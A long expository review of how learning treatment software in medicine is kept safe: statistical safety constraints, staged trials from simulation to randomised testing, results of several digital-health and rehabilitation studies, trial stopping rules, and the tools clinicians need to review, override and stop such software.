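A fixed threshold such as pain below 5 doesn't show whether a patient would have done better with ordinary treatment. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, define safety by that comparison. A new treatment counts as safe if its outcome is no more than a tolerance ω below what standard care would have brought. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so their method estimates a high value for it and requires

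outcome − upper estimate for standard care + ω ≥ 0.

The upper estimate comes from *conformal prediction*. The software predicts the outcomes of earlier patients who had standard care, then checks how far their actual outcomes exceeded the predictions. If 95% of the actual outcomes were below the prediction plus 4 points, the upper estimate for a new patient is the prediction plus 4. This doesn't require outcomes to follow a bell curve, but earlier and new patients have to be comparable. If a new hospital treats older people, the software has to weight the earlier patients correctly for age.

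The method then keeps the share of unsafe results at or below a chosen rate over a series of decisions. It widens its margin after too many violations and narrows it after few. A rate of 5% would still allow 50 violations in 1,000 decisions, and a broken hip would count the same as a sore knee. Avery and colleagues write that controlling this rate is not enough for most medical uses.

The method could also be too cautious in rehabilitation. Suppose 30 minutes is standard care, with an average reward of 6 and a standard deviation of 6. If the software can't predict who will do well, the 95% upper estimate for standard care is about 16. With a tolerance of 2, a patient has to gain 14 points on a new level for that level to count as safe. If 40 minutes averages 8 with the same spread, only 16% of patients would reach 14. The software would nearly always return to standard care, although the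 new level is better on average. Avery and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overcaution.

In tests on a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and synthetic data, the method kept violations below the chosen rate. None of the tests involved medical data.

### Safety between clinical contacts

Wang and colleagues require that the patient stay safe at every moment of treatment with probability at least 1 − α. Because clinicians can't check constantly, the software applies a stricter limit at each contact to allow for how far the patient could deteriorate before the next one.

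Suppose the knee patient's pain must stay at or below 6 and can rise by at most half a point a day. The limit at each contact is then

current pain + 0.5 × days until the next contact ≤ 6.

If her pain is 4, someone has to check on her within four days, and if it is 5, within two. The software chooses the treatment and the date of the next contact together. It can schedule at most K contacts and has to divide the permitted risk among them. In the main theorem, the risk at each contact can be at most α/(2K), which is about 0.3% for α = 5% and a maximum of eight contacts.

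The approach was tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment built from one representative patient's intensive care records. The safety limit was a blood lactate of 8.5 mmol/L, and there were at most eight contacts. A standard method for constrained problems kept all 500 simulated treatments safe when it chose the contact times, but only 0.6% when the contacts were evenly spaced. Two methods that chose the times without a safety constraint kept only 26% and 3% of treatments safe.

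Such large differences suggest that timing matters a great deal in this simulator, but they don't show how much it would matter on a ward. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the calculated margin with a constant one, so the results don't test the formula. "Safe" also had a narrow meaning, since a healthy person's lactate is usually below 2. One constrained method kept 99.6% of treatments safe, but its rate of appropriate treatment increases was only 16%, compared with 88% for the method that kept all treatments safe.

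The simulators need testing. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of simulators in which each patient's model learns only from that patient's records, with some built-in physiology. If doctors never gave the patient a high dose, the simulated response to one comes largely from the model's assumptions.

### Limits, assumptions and signs of failure

A clinic can combine several of these methods, for example using SafeOpt to decide which levels can be tried and bounded randomisation to choose among them. It then has to watch for the ways each method can fail.

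| Method | What is bounded | What must be true | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded randomisation | The probability of each permitted option | Every permitted option is acceptable, and the recorded odds are the real ones | Patients get an option more or less often than the records imply, or keep getting one that is clearly worse |
| Continual reassessment method | The estimated rate of severe side effects, which stays near a target | Risk rises with the dose, and side effects appear before the next patients start | More side effects than the curve predicts, or side effects that appear after the dose has gone up |
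| Escalation with overdose control | The estimated chance that the next dose is too high | As above, and the starting assumptions give enough weight to bad cases | As above, or a trial that stays at the lowest dose without side effects |
| SafeOpt and StageOpt | The pessimistic estimate of harm for each option | Similar options have similar effects, and the patient's response is stable | Harm above the pessimistic estimate, repeated tests at the edge of the range, or no new options |
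| Constrained Markov decision process | The average total harm under the policy | The model or data are accurate for every group of patients | An acceptable average with frequent harm in one group |
| Counterfactually safe reinforcement learning | The estimated share of patients who do worse than under another treatment | The records have no hidden confounding, and the assumed correlation is about right | Recommendations that change with the assumed correlation |
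| Comparison with standard care | The share of results that fall too far below standard care | Earlier patients are comparable with new ones, or the weights correct for the differences | Too many poor results after a change in the patients, or a constant return to standard care |
| Safety between contacts | The chance of leaving the safe range at any moment | The assumed speed of deterioration is high enough | Emergencies between appointments, or more contacts than staff can manage |

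## Testing the system in patients, stage by stage

The methods for safe exploration all depend on assumptions about patients, such as how quickly a knee can get worse between appointments. Only tests with patients can show whether these assumptions hold. To limit the risk, a team can give the software control in stages and write down beforehand what it has to show at each one. For the knee software, the stages could look like this:

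| Stage | Who chooses the exercise level | What the team has to show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software, for virtual patients | It stays in the safe range even when data are missing, and does better than simple rules in several different simulators |
| Silent running | The physiotherapist, who can't see the software's recommendation | Measurements arrive in time, and reviewers find no dangerous recommendations |
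| Approved advice | The physiotherapist, who sees the recommendation and accepts or rejects it | Physiotherapists understand the advice and catch the bad recommendations, and patients have no more flare-ups than usual |
| Limited automatic action | The software, within a narrow range | Patients do what the software has on record, the stop rules and fallback plan work, and harm stays below an agreed limit |
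| Randomised trial | The software in one group, physiotherapists in the other | Patients do better on an outcome that matters to them |

### From simulation to automatic treatment

Simulation is inexpensive and exposes crude errors, but simulated patients respond the way the designers think real patients respond. The team behind Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, had brushing data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that nobody in that study had received messages. The data could show how people brush without prompts, but the team had to assume the effect of a prompt. A team in this position can at least test its software under different assumptions, with large effects, small effects and none.

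In silent running, the software receives live data and makes a recommendation every Monday, but nobody acts on it. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, the software might calculate the new level at noon, before physiotherapists enter the function scores in the evening. A 12-week run with 200 patients produces 2,400 recommendations to check. If 400 differ from the physiotherapist's choice, two other physiotherapists can compare the two levels without knowing which came from the software.

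A high rate of agreement with the physiotherapist doesn't show that the software is good, since software that always agrees adds nothing. Silent running also can't show how patients would have done at the levels the software recommended, because they weren't treated at those levels. Finding that out requires a stage in which the recommendations affect treatment.

The first stage of testing in patients is usually a small study in which clinicians approve each recommendation. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems driven by artificial intelligence* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting these studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system and what training they had, how often users agreed with it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether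 the software changed during the study. Describing the changes can take a lot of space when a policy is updated every week. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still find that the system performs poorly.

When the software first acts by itself, its range should be narrower than the safe range. For example, it could choose only durations from 20 to 30 minutes, and only for patients without swelling, while a physiotherapist phones each patient every week. If 100 patients finish without a serious fall, the true rate of serious falls could still be as high as 3%, so the team should widen the range one limit at a time and continue to count serious falls.

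None of these stages shows that the software improves recovery, because most people get better after a knee replacement anyway. Showing that requires a randomised trial in which the comparison group gets good usual care. If the software group has a weekly check and the other group only gets a leaflet, the trial mostly measures the benefit of a weekly check.

### Randomising the same patient more than once

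An ordinary trial assigns each patient to a treatment once, so it isn't well suited to testing a treatment that changes over time. Two other designs randomise the same person repeatedly.

A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* compares treatment sequences. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 knee patients to start at 20 minutes of exercise a day and 100 to start at 30. After four weeks, patients who have improved enough carry on, and the researchers randomise the others again, either to one more level of exercise or to an extra weekly session with a physiotherapist. Each combination of a starting level and a second step is a simple dynamic treatment regime, so this trial compares four regimes.

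Take the regime "start at 30 minutes and add a weekly session if that isn't enough". Suppose 50 of the 100 patients who start at 30 minutes respond, and gain 30 points of function on average. Of the other 50, 25 get the extra session and gain 18 points. The plain average for these 75 patients is

(50 × 30 + 25 × 18) / 75 = 26.

This is too high, because half of all patients under this regime would be non-responders, and only a third of these 75 are. Each non-responder therefore has to count twice:

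(50 × 30 + 2 × 25 × 18) / 100 = 24.

The design can show that a starting treatment that looks worse after four weeks leads to a better result after twelve. But the groups shrink at each step, and the trial tests only a few regimes that people wrote in advance. The protocol *Efficacy of a personalized, response-based transdiagnostic intervention for emotional disorders* describes a simpler trial of online therapy with only the second step. People who respond slowly either continue the programme by themselves or also get a more intensive form that combines self-help with other support.

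A *micro-randomised trial* randomises many small decisions, often several a day. The first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity, did this with 37 inactive adults. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the app could send a suggestion at five points each day and did so with a probability of 0.6. Over six weeks, this gives 37 adults × 42 days × 5 points = 7,770 possible decisions.

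The researchers compared step counts in the 30 minutes after each decision, depending on whether a suggestion was sent. They could also check whether the effect depended on the situation. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) gives the example that if suggestions work only at home or at work, the next version should send them only there. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion raised the step count by 14% on average (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start and faded over the following weeks, which a comparison of totals at the end of the study would have missed.

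This design measures immediate effects, so it suits reminders better than exercise loads. If the researchers randomised the knee patient's exercise level every Monday, swelling from one week's exercise would affect the next week's result. Even for reminders, a few extra steps after a message don't show that anyone is fitter six months later.

### Therapist contact for chronic pain

A trial in US veterans with chronic back pain is one of the most informative tests of learning software in patients. The software chose how much time each patient spent with a therapist, rather than a drug or an exercise. Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, compared it with a standard programme of ten 45-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

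Every week, the software recommended a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session or an automated one with a recorded message from the therapist. It learned from automated daily calls in which patients reported how they were doing. An earlier protocol, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, planned to use step counts as the reward and an algorithm called LinUCB, which gives each option the score

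score = estimated benefit + α × uncertainty

and picks the highest. Suppose a 45-minute session is expected to bring 300 extra steps a day with an uncertainty of 50, and a 15-minute session 280 with an uncertainty of 100. With α = 1 the scores are 350 and 380, so the software recommends the shorter session, partly to learn more about it. This optimism would be dangerous with insulin, but here the cost of a mistake was usually a week with too little support.

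The protocol also set out safeguards. Every patient would begin with a full session, and a panel of experts could restrict the software's choices. One possible rule would give two full sessions to any patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row, whatever the software selected.

The trial enrolled 278 patients and put 1.4 of them in the software group for every one in the comparison group, so that the software had more to learn from. The main outcome was a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. This was a sensible choice, because software can raise step counts without reducing disability. Neuroscience News gives these results:

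| Outcome | With the software | Standard programme |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in disability at 3 months | 0.72 points lower (95% confidence interval 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) | – |
| Difference in disability at 6 months | 1.24 points lower (2.48 lower to 0) | – |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at 6 months | 37% | 19% |
| Completed all 10 weeks | 82% | 57% |

The software group needed less than half the therapist time. This is good evidence that the programme saved time without making patients worse off, and weaker evidence that it made them better. Some of the difference in completion may be because an automated call is easier to fit in than a 45-minute session.

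The trial doesn't show that the learning was necessary. Therapists could also use a fixed rule to shorten sessions for patients who are doing well, and only a third group treated that way could show whether the software did better. The protocol included a partial test, comparing the two groups separately for patients who enrolled early and late. If the software improves with experience, its advantage should be larger among the later patients. Each period has its own comparison group, so a general change in care over the years wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

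### HeartSteps and Oralytics

After the first HeartSteps trial, the team added an algorithm that learned when each person was likely to respond to a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early data on eight people, who wore an activity tracker for a week before the suggestions started. Once the suggestions began, they took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than in that first week, and seven of the eight improved. There was no comparison group, so the increase could also be due to the weather or to enthusiasm for a new app.

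A larger trial followed with 91 people who had mildly raised blood pressure. Suppose the software sent one of them most of her suggestions in the evening. It may have learned that she responds better then, but because step counts vary a lot and the software chooses partly at random, some users will show such a pattern by chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) introduces a way to check by simulating the trial many times, using the same algorithm, with users for whom the time of day makes no difference. If 30% of these simulations produce an equally strong evening pattern, the real user's pattern is poor evidence of personalisation.

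This check is useful for any system said to have adapted to a patient. Exploration alone can make the software treat two people differently, so a graph showing that difference is not enough to establish adaptation.

Oralytics decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, an hour before the person usually brushed their teeth, and updated its policy every week. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with ten people. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the main trial had 79 participants for 70 days each. At two decisions a day, that is about 11,000 decisions.

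All 79 participants used the app, so the trial can't show whether they brushed better than they would have without it. Because the software chose partly at random whether to send a prompt, researchers can still estimate how a prompt affected the next brushing. The trial also revealed practical problems that simulation leaves out. For example, another organisation managed the app and the toothbrush data, so the algorithm depended on systems its designers didn't control. The designers built automatic checks to monitor the algorithm. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planned a randomised trial as the next phase, as they report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*.

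### Learned messages compared with random ones

To test whether learning helps, a trial needs a comparison group that gets the same kind of treatment without the learning. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger and colleagues, 2024) had no such group. It gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their medicine. Software used these records to choose the content of text messages to one group, and the other group got no messages. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that got messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This result supports sending messages, but messages chosen at random might have worked just as well.

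Two larger and more recent trials did include random messages. In StayWell, a 60-day programme, people received texts with mental health tips and rated their mood each day. The software chose which of six kinds of tip to send, if any, and at which of three times of day. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's choices with random tips and with mood questions alone. Among 1,121 adults, symptoms of depression fell by 25% and anxiety by 24%, with no significant difference between the three groups. An analysis after the fact suggested that the learning helped people with mild symptoms, but a new trial would be needed to confirm this.

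A coding error also meant that 97 people in the learning group didn't get the messages the algorithm was supposed to choose, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. The system had assigned people to the groups in equal numbers, but the learning group still had 378 people after the removals, compared with 377 and 366 in the others. The team may have recruited replacements later, in which case the groups also differ in when they took part.

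As one safeguard, StayWell raised an alert when a reply contained a word such as "kill" or "die". Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false, because "skills" contains "kill" and "San Diego" contains "die". The other flagged real distress, and a researcher contacted the person and sent crisis numbers.

PEARL tested messages about physical activity in the Fitbit app. Each day, its software chose one of six message themes and whether to send the message in the morning or afternoon. The team retrained the software every week on all participants' results. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) compared these messages with random messages, messages based on an initial survey, and no messages.

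| Comparison group | Extra daily steps with learning, month 1 | Month 2 (main outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 (p < 0.001) | 210 (p = 0.01) |
| Random messages | 218 (p = 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 (p = 0.002) | No significant difference |

Lee and colleagues conclude that learning outperformed fixed rules, but it did so only in the first month, and their planned main comparison was the two-month one. The trial enrolled 13,463 people and analysed 7,711, and the results could be biased if people's reasons for leaving differed between groups. All participants were Fitbit users rather than patients.

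It is also unclear how much the software explored. Lee and colleagues define ε as the share of random choices and give it as 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration. If the definition is right, 70% to 80% of the messages in the learning group were random, but if the other statement is right, only 20% to 30% were. The higher share would help explain why that group did little better than the random group.

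So far, these trials provide little evidence that choosing messages with machine learning works better than choosing them at random for longer than a few weeks. This may be because each message has too small an effect for there to be much to learn. The choice of exercise level may matter more, but it also carries more risk.

### Insulin doses in hospital

A wrong insulin dose can do serious harm, so testing in stages matters more. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained software on hospital records to recommend insulin doses. They first compared its recommendations with those of doctors, including in a review by experts who didn't know which were which, and then tested the system in 16 hospital patients. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L during the trial.

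The study had no comparison group, and doctors treating hospital patients for high blood glucose usually bring it down. The result therefore supports a larger trial but doesn't show that the software doses better than doctors. Sixteen patients are also far too few to detect rare episodes of very low blood glucose. Self-adjusting insulin pumps have much stronger evidence because they went on to randomised trials.

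### Rehabilitation on the same stages

Most rehabilitation software that learns by trial and error is still at the simulation stage. Dong and colleagues tested their knee ligament software on 500 new virtual patients against two fixed programmes, one cautious and one aggressive. Virtual patients using the software returned to light activity 15% faster than those on the cautious programme. Their re-injury rate was 2.8%, compared with 7.0% on the aggressive programme. The abstract reports this as a 40% reduction, but it is 60%.

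Dong and colleagues also removed the module that predicts long-term recovery, and the re-injury rate rose from 2.8% to 3.4%. In 500 patients, that is 17 injuries instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The virtual patients are injured when the load exceeds the strength of the healing tissue by a set factor, and software can learn that rule far more easily than it can predict an injury in a real knee.

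The simulator's assumptions matter just as much in *Personalized rehabilitation approach for reaching movement using reinforcement learning* (Pelosi, Roth and colleagues, 2024). Its virtual reality game uses Q-learning to decide where to place the next bubble for the patient to pop. The reward is high if the patient reaches the bubble with difficulty, low if they can't reach it, and slightly negative if it is easy. In two simulated cases of ten sessions each, the game learned to place more bubbles where reaching was hard. This shows that the algorithm can find the edge of a patient's range, but not that practising there helps or that a patient with a sore shoulder can tolerate it.

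In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) tried to make simulated patients more realistic. They asked 33 clinicians and other rehabilitation staff to exercise with a robot while acting as patients of different abilities. The researchers used the 63 sessions (5,187 repetitions) to model how much patients manage and how tired they say they are. They then trained the robot's policy in simulation to choose how many repetitions to request.

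Clinicians know a great deal about how patients behave, so this is a reasonable way to start when tests with patients would be premature. But simulated patients who are asked to do too much only report more exertion. They don't get injured, and they can do just as much in the next set. The reward also weights repetitions four times as heavily as exertion. A policy that works well in this simulation could still overload someone with a healing fracture.

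The next step is often a test with healthy people. Tamantini, Lauretti and Zollo (2025), in *An online reinforcement learning method to improve control adaptability in robot-aided rehabilitation*, used Q-learning to adjust the stiffness and speed of a robot arm during reaching exercises. The software could raise, lower or keep each setting. Sixteen healthy people took part, along with eight who simulated an impairment. In the second group, the reward rose by an average of 0.08, less than the standard deviation of 0.13. People who imitate a weak arm also don't tire or feel pain as stroke patients do.

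In *Motor improvement estimation and task adaptation for personalized robot-aided therapy*, Giang, Pirondini and colleagues (2020) included patients, but only two, and their software followed a model instead of exploring. A robot guided the arm to targets and replaced a target once the patient had stopped improving on it. To imitate recovery, the researchers inverted what 17 healthy people saw, so they had to relearn how to reach. The software adapted its pace, moving the faster learners on to 7.7 new targets on average and the slower ones to 2.6. Both stroke patients kept their improvements on targets that the robot had dropped and later brought back, but the study had no comparison patients, so it is unclear whether this was due to the timing.

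Some questions about exercise can be answered with a *single-patient trial*, in which one person tries two treatments several times in a planned or random order. Suppose the knee patient wants to know whether cycling or step exercises hurt less, but her pain falls by half a point a week whichever she does, from 5 to 4.5, 4 and 3.5. If she cycles for two weeks and then does steps for two, her average pain is 4.75 with cycling and 3.75 with steps, so steps wrongly appear to hurt less. If she cycles in the first and fourth weeks and does steps in the second and third, both averages are 4.25. This order only works if her recovery is steady and one week's exercise doesn't affect the next week's pain.

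*Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* compares single-patient trials with standard care, with half of its 212 participants in each group. A clinic could run the same comparison for exercise to find out whether the extra measuring is worth it.

At the last stage, randomised trials have tested AI-guided exercise, but not necessarily with software that explores. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Assessment and Correction System*, randomised 80 patients after knee ligament surgery. A camera system assessed how patients squatted, lunged and balanced, then suggested exercises, which a therapist reviewed and adjusted. The system also corrected patients' movements during training. After four months, the average knee function score was 68.5 out of 100 with the system and 66.1 with conventional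 rehabilitation (p = 0.03).

The 2.5-point difference is small and may not come from the software. The AI group had three supervised sessions a week for 12 weeks at a rehabilitation centre, while the research team followed up the other group at home by phone and messages. Thirty-six sessions with a therapist and a nurse could easily explain the difference. A fair test would give both groups the same number of supervised sessions. Zhu and colleagues also write that the AI group had significantly better knee movement at four months, but they report p = 0.10 for that comparison.

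### What a trial of changing software estimates

When a trial tests a drug, the last patient gets the same drug as the first. If the software keeps learning, the last patient gets a different policy. Suppose 300 knee patients use the software and 300 have usual care. Compared with usual care in the same period, the first 100 software patients lose 1 point of function, the next 100 gain 1 and the last 100 gain 3. The trial's overall result is

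(100 × (−1) + 100 × 1 + 100 × 3) / 300 = 1.

This figure is correct for the patients in the trial, but it doesn't describe any single version of the software. A clinic that buys the final version might expect 3 points, but that estimate is much less precise because it is based on only a third of the patients. If the clinic's copy starts learning from scratch, its first 100 patients may lose a point too.

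Software that pools data also makes patients' results depend on one another. If three of the first ten patients on 40 minutes happen to have a flare-up, the software may avoid that level for everyone who comes later. A trial of 300 patients therefore gives only one example of how the software learns. Repeating the trial could produce a different policy. Running a separate copy at each of ten clinics would give ten examples, but each copy would learn more slowly.

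The simplest solution is to let the software learn in the earlier stages and freeze it for the randomised trial. The result applies to the frozen version, as it does for PETRUSHKA, which never learned from the patients in its trial. If the software is meant to keep learning in routine use, the trial has to test the whole procedure, including how often the software updates, what it may change and who checks it. The researchers should then keep every version so they can work out later which policy each patient had.

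### When to stop the trial

The stop rules in the safe range protect individual patients. A trial also needs rules for stopping the software for everyone. The team has to write these before the first patient starts, because they will be tempted to explain away bad results later.

Suppose 5% of patients with usual care have a serious flare-up within 12 weeks. The team could agree to pause the trial if there are 4 serious flare-ups among the first 20 patients in the software group, 6 among the first 40 or 8 among the first 60. If the true rate with the software is also 5%, the chance of a false alarm across all three checks is below 4%. If the true rate is 20%, the trial has a 59% chance of pausing based on the first 20 patients, and at least an 84% chance of pausing by the fortieth.

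The pace of recruitment affects how many people are exposed before the rule can be applied. If five patients start each week, another 60 will have started by the time the twentieth finishes 12 weeks. At the pace of Oralytics, which recruited about five people every two weeks, another 30 would have started. The team should also pause as soon as the fourth flare-up occurs rather than wait until all 20 patients have finished.

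Two flare-ups in 60 patients are reassuring about the versions of the system those patients used, but may be little evidence about a version that started yesterday and recommends 40 minutes twice as often. The team can count flare-ups separately for each major update and allow updates only once a month, so that enough patients use each version for the team to judge it.

Stopping a trial early for benefit requires a stricter threshold. If researchers test for a difference five times during a trial and stop the first time p is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early can also leave too few patients for a convincing result, as happened in the Michigan ECMO trial.

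Some rules should concern the software instead of the patients. In StayWell, checking each day that the messages sent matched the ones the algorithm chose might have caught the coding error before it affected 97 people. For the knee software, the team could pause the trial if more than 5% of Monday recommendations use missing or outdated scores, or if any patient gets a level outside the safe range.

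An independent committee should decide whether to restart testing, since the company and the researchers both have an interest in continuing. In the meantime, patients in the software group go back to their physiotherapist's plan. The researchers keep measuring these patients' recovery and still count them in the software group, because leaving out patients who did badly on the software's plans would make the software look safer than it is.

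## What clinicians must be able to see, change and stop

When a trial ends, the researchers who checked the software's recommendations move on, and the clinic has to supervise it alone. Hospitals and companies often promise "clinical oversight" without saying what the clinician will do. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, cites recent work arguing that, besides being present, clinicians need the knowledge to judge the advice, time to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

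### The tasks of oversight

For the knee patient's physiotherapist, oversight consists of six tasks, and the software has to support each of them:

| Task | What the software has to provide |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and limits for this patient | Settings for the weight of pain, the ceiling and temporary restrictions, which apply from the next recommendation |
| See the recommendation with its reason and uncertainty | "40 minutes. Pain 4, no swelling. Average reward 5, could be 1 to 9, based on nine patients" |
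| Know whether it is an exploratory choice | A label that gives the probability of the choice and the level that looks best so far |
| Change or refuse it | A way to pick another level in one step and add a reason |
| Stop the software | One button for this patient and one for the whole clinic, both of which start the fallback plan |
| Learn of patients it handles badly | Monthly counts of flare-ups and refused recommendations for each group of patients |

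Suppose the software picks 40 minutes for the third Monday as an exploratory choice. If the choice is labelled as exploratory, the physiotherapist knows that 30 minutes looks slightly better so far and that she only has to decide whether 40 is acceptable. Otherwise, she will probably assume that 40 minutes looks better based on the data, and she may set aside her own doubts. Ideally, she rules out unsuitable levels before the software draws one, rather than refusing them afterwards.

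The reason should also show which information was missing. The software may recommend 40 minutes whether the patient reported no swelling or a fault let a missing answer through, but the clinician has reason to phone her only if the answer is missing. Liew and colleagues also want clinicians to be able to compare schedules on the patient's digital twin and see how the forecast changes if, for example, she tires more easily.

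A stop button is useful only if the clinic can manage without the software. If the clinic stops the software for 400 patients and each needs a ten-minute call to agree on a new plan, the calls will take about 67 hours. The fallback plan of gentle bending is meant to last only a day or two, so the clinic has to know in advance who will make the calls. Otherwise staff may hesitate to stop software they suspect is faulty.

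The last task needs counts because clinicians may not notice a pattern on their own. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The participants only chose whether to give a treatment, had much less information than they would in practice, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. A physiotherapist who treats five people over 85 in a year has even less chance of noticing that the software overloads patients of that age. A monthly report could show that physiotherapists across all clinics refuse 30% of the recommendations for this age group and only 5% of those for other patients.

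### Approval, exceptions and audit

Clinicians can approve each recommendation before it reaches the patient, review only the exceptions, or audit a sample of decisions afterwards. Approving each one gives every patient some protection, but it takes the most time and is impossible for an insulin pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes.

Suppose a clinic has 400 knee patients and the software makes one recommendation a week for each. A physiotherapist who spends two minutes on each recommendation needs 800 minutes, or about 13 hours a week. If 5% of the recommendations are unsafe, that makes 20 a week, and if she catches 70% of them, 6 get through. Hard limits can reduce this number before she looks. If they block 90% of the unsafe recommendations, the number that gets through is

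400 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 a week,

or about one every 12 days.

This calculation assumes that the two checks' misses are unrelated. But if nobody has recorded a swollen knee, the swelling limit doesn't apply, and a physiotherapist who looks at the same record won't see a problem either. By themselves, the limits would miss 2 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and the physiotherapist would miss 6. The number that reach patients could therefore be anywhere from 0 a week, if the physiotherapist catches both of the recommendations the limits miss, to 2, if the physiotherapist misses them too. A physiotherapist who phones patients or looks at photos of their knees is more likely to catch what the limits miss than one who rereads the same scores.

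With review by exception, the software acts without approval in ordinary cases and refers the rest to a person. The clinic might ask to see every increase above 30 minutes, every exploratory choice and every recommendation based on few patients. Leaving the hard limits aside again, suppose these rules select 60 of the 400 recommendations and the physiotherapist spends five minutes on each, or five hours in total. If the 60 include 15 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and the extra time helps her catch 90% of those, between 6 and 7 unsafe ones get through. That is about as many as when she read everything, for less than half the work. But if the rules select only 10 of the unsafe ones, 11 get through. The safety of this approach therefore depends on the selection rules, and to check them the clinic must also review some of the cases they didn't select.

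An audit does this, although it comes too late for the patients whose records it examines. If a fault affects 5% of recommendations, a random sample of 40 records has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty recommendation. The sample must be larger to include enough patients from small groups. An audit of AI advice in Kenyan clinics, described below, included only 14 patients aged 60 or over. Reviewers found no harmful advice in those 14 records, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

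A clinic's physiotherapists could approve every decision during a patient's first month, when the software has the least data about the patient, then review exceptions and audit a sample of decisions every month. Each decision should need approval when an error could cause permanent harm and there is time to check.

### Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often doctors reject bad treatment advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluids and a vasopressor before and after seeing an AI recommendation.

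The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low. The doctors then had to say whether they would stop the recommended treatment if the system were about to give it automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help is a good safeguard if a senior colleague is available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

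In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had wanted to stop the treatment gave in.

The catch rate would probably be lower on a real ward. The doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had planned about seven minutes for each patient. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had good reason to stay alert. A physiotherapist who has just approved 50 sensible exercise levels may look less carefully at the next one. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only extreme doses as "unsafe", which may have made the advice easier to reject. An exercise level only one step too high would be harder to spot.

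If a reviewer of the 400 weekly recommendations behaved like these doctors, she would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 110 (29%) of the 380 safe ones. She would then have to make new plans for about 127 patients, most of whom didn't need one. Doctors disagree widely about doses in sepsis, so rejecting a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake. But if software chose better than clinicians, this much rejection would remove a large part of the benefit.

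### Whether explanations help

The screen in the experiment also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives according to the software's Q-values, how that dose would change the predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past patients had most influenced the recommendation. An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice only if the doctor looks at it and can see from it that something is wrong.

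Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the same 38 doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often after unsafe advice. These doctors seem to have recognised extreme doses by comparing them with what they would have given, rather than by working out where the software had gone wrong.

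A larger experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), tested whether an explanation changes what doctors prescribe. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each reviewed 16 sepsis cases on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. Compared with no advice, the AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on average and the version with an explanation by 85, so the explanation had no measurable extra influence.

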